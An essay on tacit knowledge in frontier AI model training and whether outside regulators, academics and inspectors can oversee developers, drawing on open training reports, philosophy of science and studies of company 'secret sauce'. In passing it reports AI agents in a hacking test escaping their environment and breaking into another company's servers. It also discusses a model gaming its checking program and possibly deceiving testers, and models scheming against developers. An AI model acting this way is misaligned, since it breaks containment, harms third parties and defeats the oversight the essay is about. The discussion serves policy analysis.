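# Tacit knowledge in training frontier AI models, and whether outsiders can oversee what they have never done

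## What training a frontier model involves, and what tacit knowledge means

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training a model means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until its predictions are good. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train models at or near the highest current level of capability and are known as frontier developers. Regulators, academics and independent evaluators try to check this work, usually without having taken part in a frontier training run.

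People disagree about how much that matters. Their disagreement is about tacit knowledge, a term from the philosophy of science for know-how that nobody has put into words well enough for a reader to use, and that perhaps nobody can. To judge how much of it AI training involves, it helps to know roughly what the engineers do.

### From design to testing

No frontier developer publishes a full account of how it makes a model. The closest recent account is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The models are fully open because the team released their weights, training data, code and the logs of 58 training runs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the rest is public. The largest K2-Horizon model competes with strong open-weight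 models but is some way behind the best closed ones, so practice at the frontier may differ in ways that outsiders cannot see.

Developers first choose a design, including how many parameters the model will have, in how many layers, and how much of the network to use for each piece of text. Hardly anybody starts from nothing. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long practical guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, advises modifying a proven design because other people have already found its faults. The K2 Team did this, taking the layer counts and widths of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3. Anyone who releases a model's weights also releases most of its design, since nobody could run the model otherwise. Closed developers mostly keep their designs secret. *Behold Mythos!*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, lists the parameter count, architecture, training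 data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

Engineers then test design changes through ablations, small experiments that each change one choice to see what difference it makes. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the announcement of a 3-billion-parameter model, describes a typical one. It concerned attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another. The team wanted to know whether a form of attention that uses less memory would reduce the model's quality. It trained a test model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), under one per cent of the finished model's training data, and found a large saving in memory and no loss of performance.

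Results are often less clear than that. When the K2 Team was deciding how much text its flagship should process at each step, it tested small models of three widths. With less text per step, the narrowest and widest did better on held-out text, by 1.1% and 0.4%, but the one in between did 0.1% worse. The team had to judge whether this was enough evidence, and it halved the amount it had planned. It is unusual in publishing the result that didn't fit. Developers usually publish the ablations that support the final design and leave out the others. Hugging Face complains that published reports show only what worked. Tunstall, one of the playbook's writers, says in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper".

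The team then chooses the data mixture, the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other data. These proportions substantially affect the finished model, and finding good ones by trial and error is expensive, as *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out. Small tests can also mislead, so the K2 Team chose its mixture by predicting how each candidate would score at full scale. This led it to use more web text.

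Developers guard this step most closely. According to the K2 Team, open releases disclose the pipelines that build training data less often than any other part. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. In the system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data. Synthetic data is text that other models wrote.

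Pretraining uses most of the computing power. The model reads a passage and predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Engineers call the size of the error the loss, and they watch it fall for weeks. The K2 flagship read about 34 million tokens at each of 450,000 steps, or 15.1 trillion tokens, and the team changed its data mixture nearly halfway through. Frontier runs use enormous numbers of GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. At such scales, machines break all the time. The K2 Team treats automatic restarts as routine and saves a copy of the model every 250 steps. Sometimes the loss jumps, and an engineer has to decide how far back to restart the run. Developers may publish the rough number of tokens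 and the hardware, but they rarely publish the logs, the saved copies or the engineers' decisions.

A pretrained model can continue text but is not yet much use as an assistant. The K2 Team adds a middle stage of training on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, which extends the longest text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Then, in post-training, the flagship model went through reinforcement learning in five separate areas, such as searching the web and using software tools. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and training strengthens whatever worked. The team merged the five resulting specialist models into one and finished with a round of training on worked examples. All of this took 13.3 days.

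The reinforcement-learning recipe for mathematics did not carry over neatly to other model sizes. On the smallest model, it made the output lose its variety, and the team worked around this by alternating mathematics with coding. Fixes like this come from many attempts. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert writes that his colleagues evaluated about 1,000 versions of a model while building Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. Closed developers describe this stage in general terms. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for instance, mentions experienced professionals who created examples of office work, but not how many examples there were or how the model learned from them.

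Testing goes on throughout, and outsiders hear more about it than about any other step. The contents page of the card Anthropic issued with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 lists training data, crowd workers and usage policy all on page 10, followed by long sections on testing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of developers by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, found the same imbalance across the industry. Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, though with limited detail on method, and they reveal least about training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

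That fall somewhat overstates the change, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also rewrote its indicators and raised the bar for several of them, according to the project's website. Still, six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself. IBM scored 95 overall, so a commercial developer can evidently tell the public a good deal if it wants to.

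### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He set it out in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and gave it its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but cannot explain how. Polanyi thought scientific work relied on such abilities, so that no report of an experiment could spell out every judgement behind it.

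Such judgements can be good. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, recalls that the physicist Robert Millikan threw out many of his runs when he measured the charge of the electron, without giving substantive reasons. Leaving them out brought his figure closer to today's accepted value. Taber also recalls cold fusion, where many laboratories reported that they had repeated the result and most later withdrew their claims. In both cases, readers needed results from elsewhere to tell whether the researchers' instincts were good, because the reports alone could not show it. An overseer who hears that the engineers "could tell" a training run was healthy is in much the same position.

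*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who call knowledge tacit when it "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition covers two very different kinds of knowledge, the kind nobody has put into words and the kind that perhaps nobody could. Carrigan's example of tacit knowledge comes from an Iranian programme whose uranium centrifuges kept destroying themselves. The engineers eventually worked out that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that tiny traces of sweat unbalanced the machines. This knowledge was tacit only in the first sense, because anyone who had it could have written down an instruction to wear gloves.

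The sociologist Harry Collins studied why Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on in person but not in writing. The examples from AI training below are not from the paper.

Concealed knowledge is what the expert will not tell, or what a journal has no room to print. Anthropic's proprietary mix is concealed knowledge.

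Mismatched salience occurs when an expert does not realise that a newcomer needs to hear about a detail, and the newcomer does not know to ask. It arises because a difficult experiment has an indefinite number of details that might matter. For example, the K2 Team recorded that when it switched its flagship model to a new data mixture, it raised the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights, gradually over 1,000 steps. A team that always did this might think it too obvious to mention, and a newcomer copying the recipe would have no reason to ask.

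Collins calls knowledge ostensive when words, diagrams and photographs cannot convey it but pointing or demonstrating can. In *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier report from the same university, the engineers say they rewind a run only for "wide, malignant spikes" in the loss. A newcomer would probably learn to recognize a malignant spike fastest by sitting beside someone who has watched a lot of loss curves.

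With unrecognised knowledge, the expert does something important without knowing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. For example, a team might run all its text through an old cleaning script that happens to remove passages that would have disrupted training. Nobody on the team could report this, even if they wanted to.

The last kind is uncognised knowledge, which people acquire by imitation without knowing how, as they do their native language. Collins leaves open whether some of it must always remain uncognised. The nearest equivalent in AI training is probably some researchers' sense of which of fifty ideas deserves an expensive test. Collins found that no uncognised knowledge passed between the Russian and Scottish physicists he watched, because both groups already shared the broad language of their science. By the same reasoning, a machine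 learning academic may lack less of this knowledge than a lawyer at a regulator, although neither has trained a frontier model.

Collins describes several ways knowledge can move out of these categories. People may reveal a hidden detail in conversation, science may explain what used to be habit, or someone may build the procedure into a turnkey machine. The K2 Team's software does the last of these to a small extent. It checks the loss every 30 minutes and rewinds the run when the numbers cross fixed thresholds, automating part of a judgement an engineer would otherwise make. The engineer still steps in when the automatic rewinding fails.

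In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins revised the scheme to have three categories. Relational tacit knowledge, the weak form, is knowledge people could make explicit with more effort but haven't. Somatic tacit knowledge, the medium form, depends on the human body and brain, as walking does. Collective tacit knowledge, the strong form, belongs to a society rather than to any one member, such as knowing how a remark's meaning changes from one company to another. Collins holds that nobody can fully write this form down.

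In his review of that book, Taber doubts that collective knowledge must remain tacit, since people evidently pick up the cues and someone might in principle list them. He also thinks relational knowledge hardly counts as tacit, because something one person knows but does not pass on is explicit for her and simply unknown to everyone else.

Most of the 2001 list looks relational, including everything concealed and every case of mismatched salience. Somatic knowledge should matter less in AI training than it did for the sapphire physicists, who had to learn by feel how much grease to put on a thread. Engineers who train models work through code and graphs, so if any of their knowledge cannot reach an outsider on paper, it is probably the collective kind.

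### Four reasons for not knowing

Taber's complaint about relational knowledge matters a good deal for oversight. An outsider may not know something about a training run because it is secret, because nobody bothered to write it down, because finding it out takes too many resources, or because nobody can write it down. Only the last kind of knowledge is tacit in the strict sense. Looser definitions also include things people have not written down, and sometimes things they are hiding.

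Disclosure rules can make companies reveal secrets, but only those the rules cover. OpenAI published a training data summary for GPT-6 Astra under the European Union's AI Act, on a form that requires a size range and the types of source. The public therefore knows that the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it from the web archive Common Crawl. OpenAI does not give proportions, which the form does not require.

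Rules can also get unwritten knowledge written down by requiring developers to record what they change during a run and why. The K2 Team's logs are evidence that a developer can produce at least some of these records. Mismatched salience is again a problem, because whoever drafts the rule has to guess which details matter, and no rule can make developers record a habit whose importance they have not noticed.

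Collins's list describes knowledge that passes from someone who has it to someone who does not, so it leaves out knowledge that is expensive to produce. In AI training, nobody may know the answer yet. Lambert says Tülu 3 used between 100 and 600 GPUs for four to five months, and that project only did post-training on existing models. A university that wants to know how a different choice would have turned out at frontier scale cannot look up the answer, and needs its own chips or access to someone else's to find out. Once a developer has run the experiment, it can write down the result, and the outsider's problem becomes secrecy. Collins recommends that scientists report how much effort a result took, in months and failed attempts, so that others know how long to persevere. A developer could do this for a training run in a paragraph.

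The remaining knowledge is strictly tacit, and people acquire it by spending time with those who have the skill or by practicing the work. Ostensive knowledge is an awkward case because written text can't convey it, but an afternoon beside an engineer might.

All four look alike to an outsider, whose question goes unanswered in each case. A developer who tells a regulator "you would have to have been there" may be unable to put the knowledge into words or may be protecting a trade secret, and may not be sure which. One way to find out is to give a competent stranger the full records and enough chips, and see whether the stranger can do the work. If not, some of what is missing is probably tacit.

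## The view that training know-how shuts outsiders out

Some writers on AI regulation think outsiders would struggle to oversee a frontier developer even if it hid nothing and the government could see all its records. An official could read in the logs of a training run that the engineers rewound the model twice, changed the data mixture and dropped a planned experiment, but she would not know which of these events mattered. The engineers would know because they had worked on earlier runs, and they wrote their notes for colleagues who had too.

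Very few people have that experience, and it is expensive to get. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and says that universities have almost no access to the most advanced systems. An official who caught up would also have to stay up to date. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former US trade regulator quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), said of industries in general that the knowledge a regulator needs is spread throughout the industry, "may even be latent", and goes out of date as the industry changes. The people who could explain it to the government mostly work for the companies the government wants to oversee.

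### The argument step by step

As premises and a conclusion, the view runs like this:

1. Developers have not published much of the knowledge that matters at the frontier.
2. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so a law that made developers disclose everything they could write down would not pass it on.
3. Overseers need this tacit knowledge to judge whether a developer is acting safely.
4. Outsiders cannot get it without running frontier training themselves.

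Therefore, outsiders depend on the companies they oversee to tell them whether those companies are acting safely.

The writers who come closest to this view each defend one or two of the premises and assume the rest. The premise with the best evidence is that important knowledge is unpublished. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), only developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how their models did in internal tests. This gap between developers and outsiders will probably remain, according to the report, even if scientists come to understand the models much better. The report gives the example of filtering training data, which can keep a model from learning about biological threats. An auditor who does not know what the developer filtered will struggle to judge how safe the model is.

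If developers published everything important, a regulator would only have to hire people who could read it. The K2 Team came close to publishing that much, but its models were some way behind the best. How much such openness helps depends on how far ahead the closed companies are, which people also dispute.

This view differs from an ordinary complaint about secrecy because it holds that much of the knowledge is tacit, and that premise has the least support. Its clearest statement is a passing remark in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When comparing safety cases with fixed rules, Buhl and colleagues write that "some tacit knowledge may be difficult to convey" even when the law requires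 developers to share information.

In a footnote, they also ask whether a developer might have good reasons for thinking a system is safe but be unable to write them down easily, and they find such cases hard to imagine in practice. The two remarks are consistent if the tacit knowledge is about making models and the reasons for thinking a model is safe can be written down. But then an overseer may not need the tacit knowledge, in which case lacking it would not shut outsiders out.

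When tacit knowledge isn't involved, the remedy is disclosure. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, software that estimates for US courts whether an offender will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but it is a statistical model that any trained reviewer with access could assess. Disclosure can still be hard to obtain. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with models that companies use only in-house, where regulators need information to oversee the models but only oversight could compel the companies to provide it. A legislature could break the circle by requiring the information in advance.

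Someone can accept that the knowledge is unpublished and tacit and still doubt that overseers need it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators have limited expertise and that private industry holds much of what they lack. They therefore want developers to be responsible for working out safety practices under broad principles, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level. The regulator would check whether the practices were good enough, which they think is significantly easier than specifying them. On this account, regulators don't need to know how to make a safe model, but they need to recognise a bad safety argument, an ability Schuett and colleagues want governments to build up urgently.

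Buhl and colleagues also favour leaving the choice of methods to developers, but they warn that regulators who no longer have to specify safety practices may rely more on industry for information and develop less expertise of their own.

Some powers require little understanding. A regulator can order a company to shut down a system without knowing its internal design, as Rost points out, although deciding when to do so is harder. The need for know-how also varies by task. Schuett and colleagues ask who could best specify each of nine safety practices. For security, they would draw on national security experts, who know about attacks by foreign states that many people in industry have never faced. For audits of training data, they doubt that standards bodies have the expertise or access to find the problems. The case for depending on insiders is therefore much stronger for data than for security.

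The last premise, that outsiders must run frontier training to learn about it, has an academic version that concerns access to computing power rather than tacit knowledge. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warned of a "tokenocracy" at a panel in September 2026. He meant that only people with GPUs and tokens (here, paid use of a model) can do the research that would hold the labs accountable. Academics without computing power cannot train large models, so they never gain experience of doing it.

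Frazier's complaint is about expense, which a government could address by buying computing power or making companies supply it. If the know-how is also tacit, computing power would not be enough. The academic would still need a few years of making her own mistakes, or colleagues who had already made them. If outsiders could learn some other way, for instance from staff who move between companies and regulators, they would be dependent only until they had learned.

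### Informational capture

Regulatory capture happens when special interests bend government action towards private ends. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, von Knebel thinks AI is especially prone to one form of it, informational capture. Companies may overwhelm officials with complex material, or give them only the evidence that suits the company. Officials who cannot check the claims or find other experts "become dependent on the very actors they oversee".

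The idea is older than the debate about AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites Wendy Wagner's 2010 *Duke Law Journal* article on information capture. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential proposal for regulating the most capable models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues warned that a regulator with too little expertise is easier to capture and less likely to enforce the rules.

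Mismatched salience would make this worse even if everyone acted in good faith, because company staff might not realize what officials need to be told. Officials could not correct for it by distrusting the company, since they would not know where to look.

Von Knebel accepts much of the argument. He writes that perhaps only people close to frontier development can anticipate new risks, and that the tension between needing industry's expertise and risking capture is unavoidable. But he wants governments to build their own capacity and borrow industry's knowledge under safeguards, rather than defer to companies.

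One of his warnings is about Boeing, which lobbied for decades for the right to certify its own work. He says that critical faults in the 737 MAX went undetected because the company was essentially regulating itself. The case is good evidence that dependence is dangerous, but weaker evidence that know-how causes it, because the government had handed the checking to Boeing and nothing in his account suggests that an outside engineer could not have found the faults.

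### What a regulator, an academic and an inspector would lack

A regulator who wants extra scrutiny for the riskiest models needs a threshold. Companies base theirs on capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in which certain abilities trigger stronger controls. Regulators have used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A US executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

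Someone who has never trained a model can easily estimate how much computation a training run used. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵.

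But a regulator can't tell from the amount of computation what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model, so a definition of the frontier should include more than computation. Suppose a developer found a data mixture that made the model above as capable as one trained with twice the computation. The engineers would know from their ablations that the threshold was now in the wrong place, but the regulator would have no such evidence.

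The regulator here mostly lacks test results, which the company could write down. It may also lack the engineers' sense of what is coming, such as which stage of training will matter most next year and whether the count of computation will cover it, and that is harder to put in a report. Rost contrasts AI with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges, and says that AI capabilities have no equivalent. A regulator can at least count computation, which is probably a large part of its appeal as a measure.

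An academic needs more than arithmetic to judge a company's safety claim. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a company argues that its model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, citing tests in which the model stays below certain red lines. The company also leaves a margin for a year of progress in prompting and in the software around the model, and for further training that uses more than a tenth of the pretraining computation.

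The academic can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, which Buhl and colleagues count as part of a reviewer's job. She also has to judge whether the evidence is good. That includes deciding whether the testers got the best performance out of the model, and Anderljung and colleagues call drawing out a new model's capabilities an "art". The margin is even harder to check, because the obvious way is to give the model the extra training and see what happens. This takes the model's weights and many chips, and the academic usually has neither.

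The reviewers of one recent incident lacked files and money, but nobody has suggested they lacked skill. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page report on it. Frazier told the September panel that they worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and on $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied. He said people still do not know how far the hack reached into OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers might well have been able to find out with the missing files.

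The inspector's position is the best support for the tacit premise. Suppose she visits a developer and sees in the log that the loss jumped one night and the engineers rewound the run. They tell her this is routine, and it probably is, since the K2 Team has software that does it automatically. She can ask for the written threshold and check that the engineers followed it. But she cannot tell from one log how many jumps a normal run has, or what a jump looks like when it comes before real trouble. Collins calls this kind of knowledge ostensive, and a single visit is unlikely to supply it.

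Most jumps in the loss have no bearing on public safety, so an inspector may not need to know what caused them. An anomaly in reinforcement learning could matter more. A model's scores might suddenly rise because it has found a way to satisfy the checking program without doing the task. The engineers might repair the checker and carry on, calling the problem routine, and they could be right that it happens often. The inspector has to decide whether it is a nuisance or a sign that the model is learning to deceive its testers. The engineers may not know either, and having seen it so often could make them less worried than they should be.

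An inspector could try to judge the engineers as she would any other experts. Rost lists the philosopher Alvin Goldman's criteria for deciding which expert to trust: how well they argue against rivals, whether other experts agree, how often they have been right, and whether they have a conflict of interest. Rost worries that these criteria fail when people apply them to AI systems, but they are also hard to apply to engineers at a closed company. The engineers' rivals work for other closed companies and have not seen the run. The engineers' past judgements are not public, and they have an interest in the run continuing. An inspector who had visited several developers would be in a better position, because she could compare what each calls routine.

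### Who gains from the argument

Companies benefit from the idea that nobody else can understand their work. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said he would rather see the key players reach an agreement among themselves than have governments write premature rules (Hetzner 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech*). Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* quotes his reason: "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible."

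The view that only insiders understand the technology also favours a regulator close to the industry. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raised the prospect that the AI industry and the US administration would soon agree on a body modelled on FINRA, which is funded by brokerage firms and polices them under government supervision. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, warned that regulation can strengthen the leading companies even when the regulator has enough expertise.

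None of this shows that the argument is wrong, since people can profit from a claim that is true. People who want more oversight also make many of the same claims. Frazier wants outside researchers to have the means to hold the labs accountable, and von Knebel wants stronger public agencies. They may have interests too, since researchers who call for more public expertise sometimes end up supplying it, but those interests differ from Schmidt's.

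Schmidt's argument for company control depends on a further premise, that the companies would use their knowledge in the public interest. Schuett and colleagues instead expect market pressure to push developers to spend too little on safety, and they want close oversight, perhaps with regulators permanently in the developers' offices. So a reader can accept all four premises and still reject self-regulation. The dependence could even be a reason for stricter rules, such as a ban on activities that nobody outside the company can check.

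The companies' interest does affect how far to trust what they say. *Law Proofing the Future*, citing the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, notes that the expertise firms offer regulators is entangled with self-interest. Regulators should be most suspicious when a company tells them that disclosure would be pointless because outsiders could not interpret the records. If a government accepts this claim, the company can keep its records private, and outsiders lose their best chance of testing whether the claim was true.

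## The view that the gap is small or short-lived

Some researchers who follow the companies closely doubt the first of the four premises, that much of the knowledge that matters at the frontier is unpublished. They agree that the companies keep secrets, but think that few of these secrets matter for safety and that the important ones get out within months.

### The crystal ball

Buck Shlegeris tries to quantify the gap in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). He runs Redwood Research, one of the two groups that reviewed the escape of OpenAI's agents. He compares taking a job at a frontier developer, where he would see the private information an employee normally sees, with staying where he is and getting a crystal ball that tells him everything he would know n months from now. He asks how large n would have to be for him to value the two equally,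 counting only information that helps make AI go well.

His answer is about two and a half months. The median answer among the company staff he has asked is similar, but he is not very sure of the figure and would like to see a proper survey.

This is the gap between an insider and an unusually well-informed outsider. Shlegeris talks to researchers at the companies all the time, hears rumours, and occasionally gets what sounds like a leak. He says many readers would arrive at a different number. For a regulator who relies on published papers and company briefings, n would presumably be longer, but Shlegeris does not estimate it.

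The test also leaves out any tacit knowledge Shlegeris would pick up by training models for a year. He counts only the information a job would give him and sets aside its other benefits, such as early use of new models.

He ranks safety practice as the most important thing insiders know that he does not. Employees know much more than he does about how their company trains models to behave well, which problems come up and how the engineers fix them. His main example is character training, the part of post-training that gives a model its personality and values. He thinks the public knows very little about the details, and that they could matter for predicting whether a model would scheme against its developers. (One commenter replied that character training is already fairly open, since OpenAI and Anthropic both write about it.) He would also like to know how insiders react to evidence that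 a model is misaligned. This isn't exactly hidden, but it is hard to judge from outside.

This ranking makes the 2.5-month figure less reassuring for a regulator. The overall gap may be small, but it is largest in how developers make models safe and what goes wrong when they try, which is what a regulator most needs to understand.

Knowledge of what new models can do comes second. Insiders used to learn this long before outsiders. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after testing them, so Shlegeris thinks employees now learn about capabilities not much faster than everybody else.

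He ranks algorithms and model designs last. He thinks no publicly known design change since GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this kind, matters for understanding misalignment, and he doesn't think data mixtures are very important either. That may be right for someone asking whether a model might deceive its makers, but the data does matter to an auditor who needs to know whether the developer filtered out material on biological threats.

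Shlegeris concedes companies have kept some secrets he would have wanted to know. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI probably learned well ahead of others that more reinforcement learning on long, many-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. It was also secretive at first about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing before answering, though Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew. All of this is now more or less public, and he suspects fewer such secrets remain.

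He was almost bound to find this, because an outsider can only list the secrets that have come out. The list is good evidence that some important secrets lasted less than a year or two, but we can learn little from it about how many have lasted longer.

One commenter on the post had the impression that the companies had kept many trade secrets from public research, and that knowledge flowed between the companies much more than out of them. The commenter could not reconcile this with the small lead that closed models seemed to have. Perhaps the open developers were learning from the closed models' outputs, or their models were worse than their scores indicated, or the secrets did not matter much.

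Another commenter came closer to the argument about tacit knowledge, saying that an employee learns more by running her own experiments, or questioning colleagues who have run them, than by reading everything in the company's files. The comment draws on reinforcement learning, which distinguishes systems that learn from their own attempts from those that learn from records of another's. If this is right, an outsider who had all the files would still be behind.

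Shlegeris argues that the gap is small now but does not expect it to stay small. If one company pulls well ahead because its own AI systems are speeding up its research, it will be under less pressure to release its models, and the gossip may stop. He therefore expects the companies to become most secretive when information matters most.

### How much of a model's performance is "secret sauce"

Shlegeris suspects that the companies don't have much "secret sauce", meaning proprietary techniques that give a lasting edge. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure it. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many subjects, and an estimate of the computation used to train it. They then fitted this equation:

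ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(c) + period effect + company effect + model effect

On the left, y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The formula turns it into log-odds, which are 0 for a score of 50% and about 2.2 for a score of 90%. This stretches the scale near the top, where each further point is harder to gain.

On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is the training computation, which the researchers estimate from the number of parameters and training tokens by the usual rule of thumb. The coefficient β, estimated at 0.79, is the gain from using ten times as much computation. A model that scores 50% would therefore score about 69% with ten times the computation, if nothing else changed.

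The period effect takes one value for each of three periods of nine to twelve months, and it measures improvements that spread through the whole field. The company effect, or secret sauce, takes one value for each of ten main developers, such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and for groups of other developers. It measures how much better their models do than those of small developers using the same computation in the same period. The model effect is the amount by which a model did better or worse than its size, date and maker would predict.

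Mertens and colleagues can express any of these effects as a multiple of computation, by raising 10 to the power of the effect divided by β. Microsoft's company effect is 1.41, so its models scored as if they had used about 60 times as much computation as a small developer's. Nvidia's multiple is about the same and DeepSeek's is 2.3. By the same conversion, shared progress meant that a model from late 2022 or early 2023 needed 7.5 times as much computation as one from two years later to get the same score.

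Differences in computation explain 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the ten main developers. Company effects explain 14% to 18%, and up to 34% when the researchers compare only large or only small models. Shared progress explains 10% or less. Differences between individual models account for much of the rest, 47% in the full sample.

Mertens and colleagues also divided the scores of two top models among the terms of the equation. Computation accounts for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top scorer of the earliest period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top scorer of the last. These shares are much larger than the 32% because they measure something different. The 32% is a measure of how well computation predicts which of several hundred models, many of them similar in size, will do better, while the 88% is the share of one enormous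 model's score that comes from its size.

Training computation grew nearly 5,000-fold between those two models. In the equation, this adds 2.9 to the log-odds, more than the whole improvement of 2.5. Shared progress adds 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's company effects adds only 0.3. The model effect subtracts 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was weaker by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

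Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives performance at the frontier and that proprietary technology matters more for making small models good. If they are right, the first premise is weaker, because an outsider who knew how many chips a company had could largely predict its best model's scores without knowing much about how the company used them.

The evidence is weakest for the leading closed models, though, which matter most here. Their developers do not publish training computation, so the figures are outside estimates. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated amount, its gain from scale would be about 0.8 smaller, and the terms for skill and secrets would be larger by the same amount. The company effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI convert to advantages of roughly 9 to 13 times over small developers, but the standard errors of those effects are nearly as large as the effects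 themselves. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no advantage to an advantage of several hundred times.

It is also hard to credit progress to computation alone, because using large amounts of it takes skill. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. But they warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. They argue that its main contribution was to make large amounts of computation usable, since longer runs on more chips break in many ways that small runs do not. In the equation, a company's skill at keeping a very large run stable appears only as more computation.

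Some of this skill is also hard to acquire on a small budget. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes techniques whose benefit grows with the size of the run. In its hypothetical example, a design that is barely worth having at 10²⁰ operations makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. An academic who tested it with a university's chips would reasonably reject it. Finding out that it works at scale would be expensive, but a developer could tell her in a sentence.

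### What a company effect contains

Mertens and colleagues say that a company effect might come from a firm's fine-tuning methods, high-quality datasets, teacher models or engineering excellence. The equation combines all of these into one number per developer, so it can't show which of them a company has.

A data recipe is concealed knowledge, which a disclosure rule could require developers to reveal, while engineering excellence could well be tacit. A teacher model may be neither secret nor tacit. It is an existing model whose outputs a developer uses to train a new one, the student, in a method known as distillation. The equation counts only the student's computation, so money spent on the teacher looks like skill on the part of the company that trained the student. Some developers reject distillation. Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, says capabilities should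 be "learned, not inherited", because distillation is faster but leaves a model harder to steer.

Data on how a company's advantage changes over time could help show whether it lies in the data recipe or in the people. If other developers caught up soon after the company published its recipe, the advantage was probably in the recipe. If the advantage followed a group of engineers to their next employer, it was in the people. Mertens and colleagues could not test this, because their equation gives each company a single effect for the whole period and they had too few models to let that effect vary.

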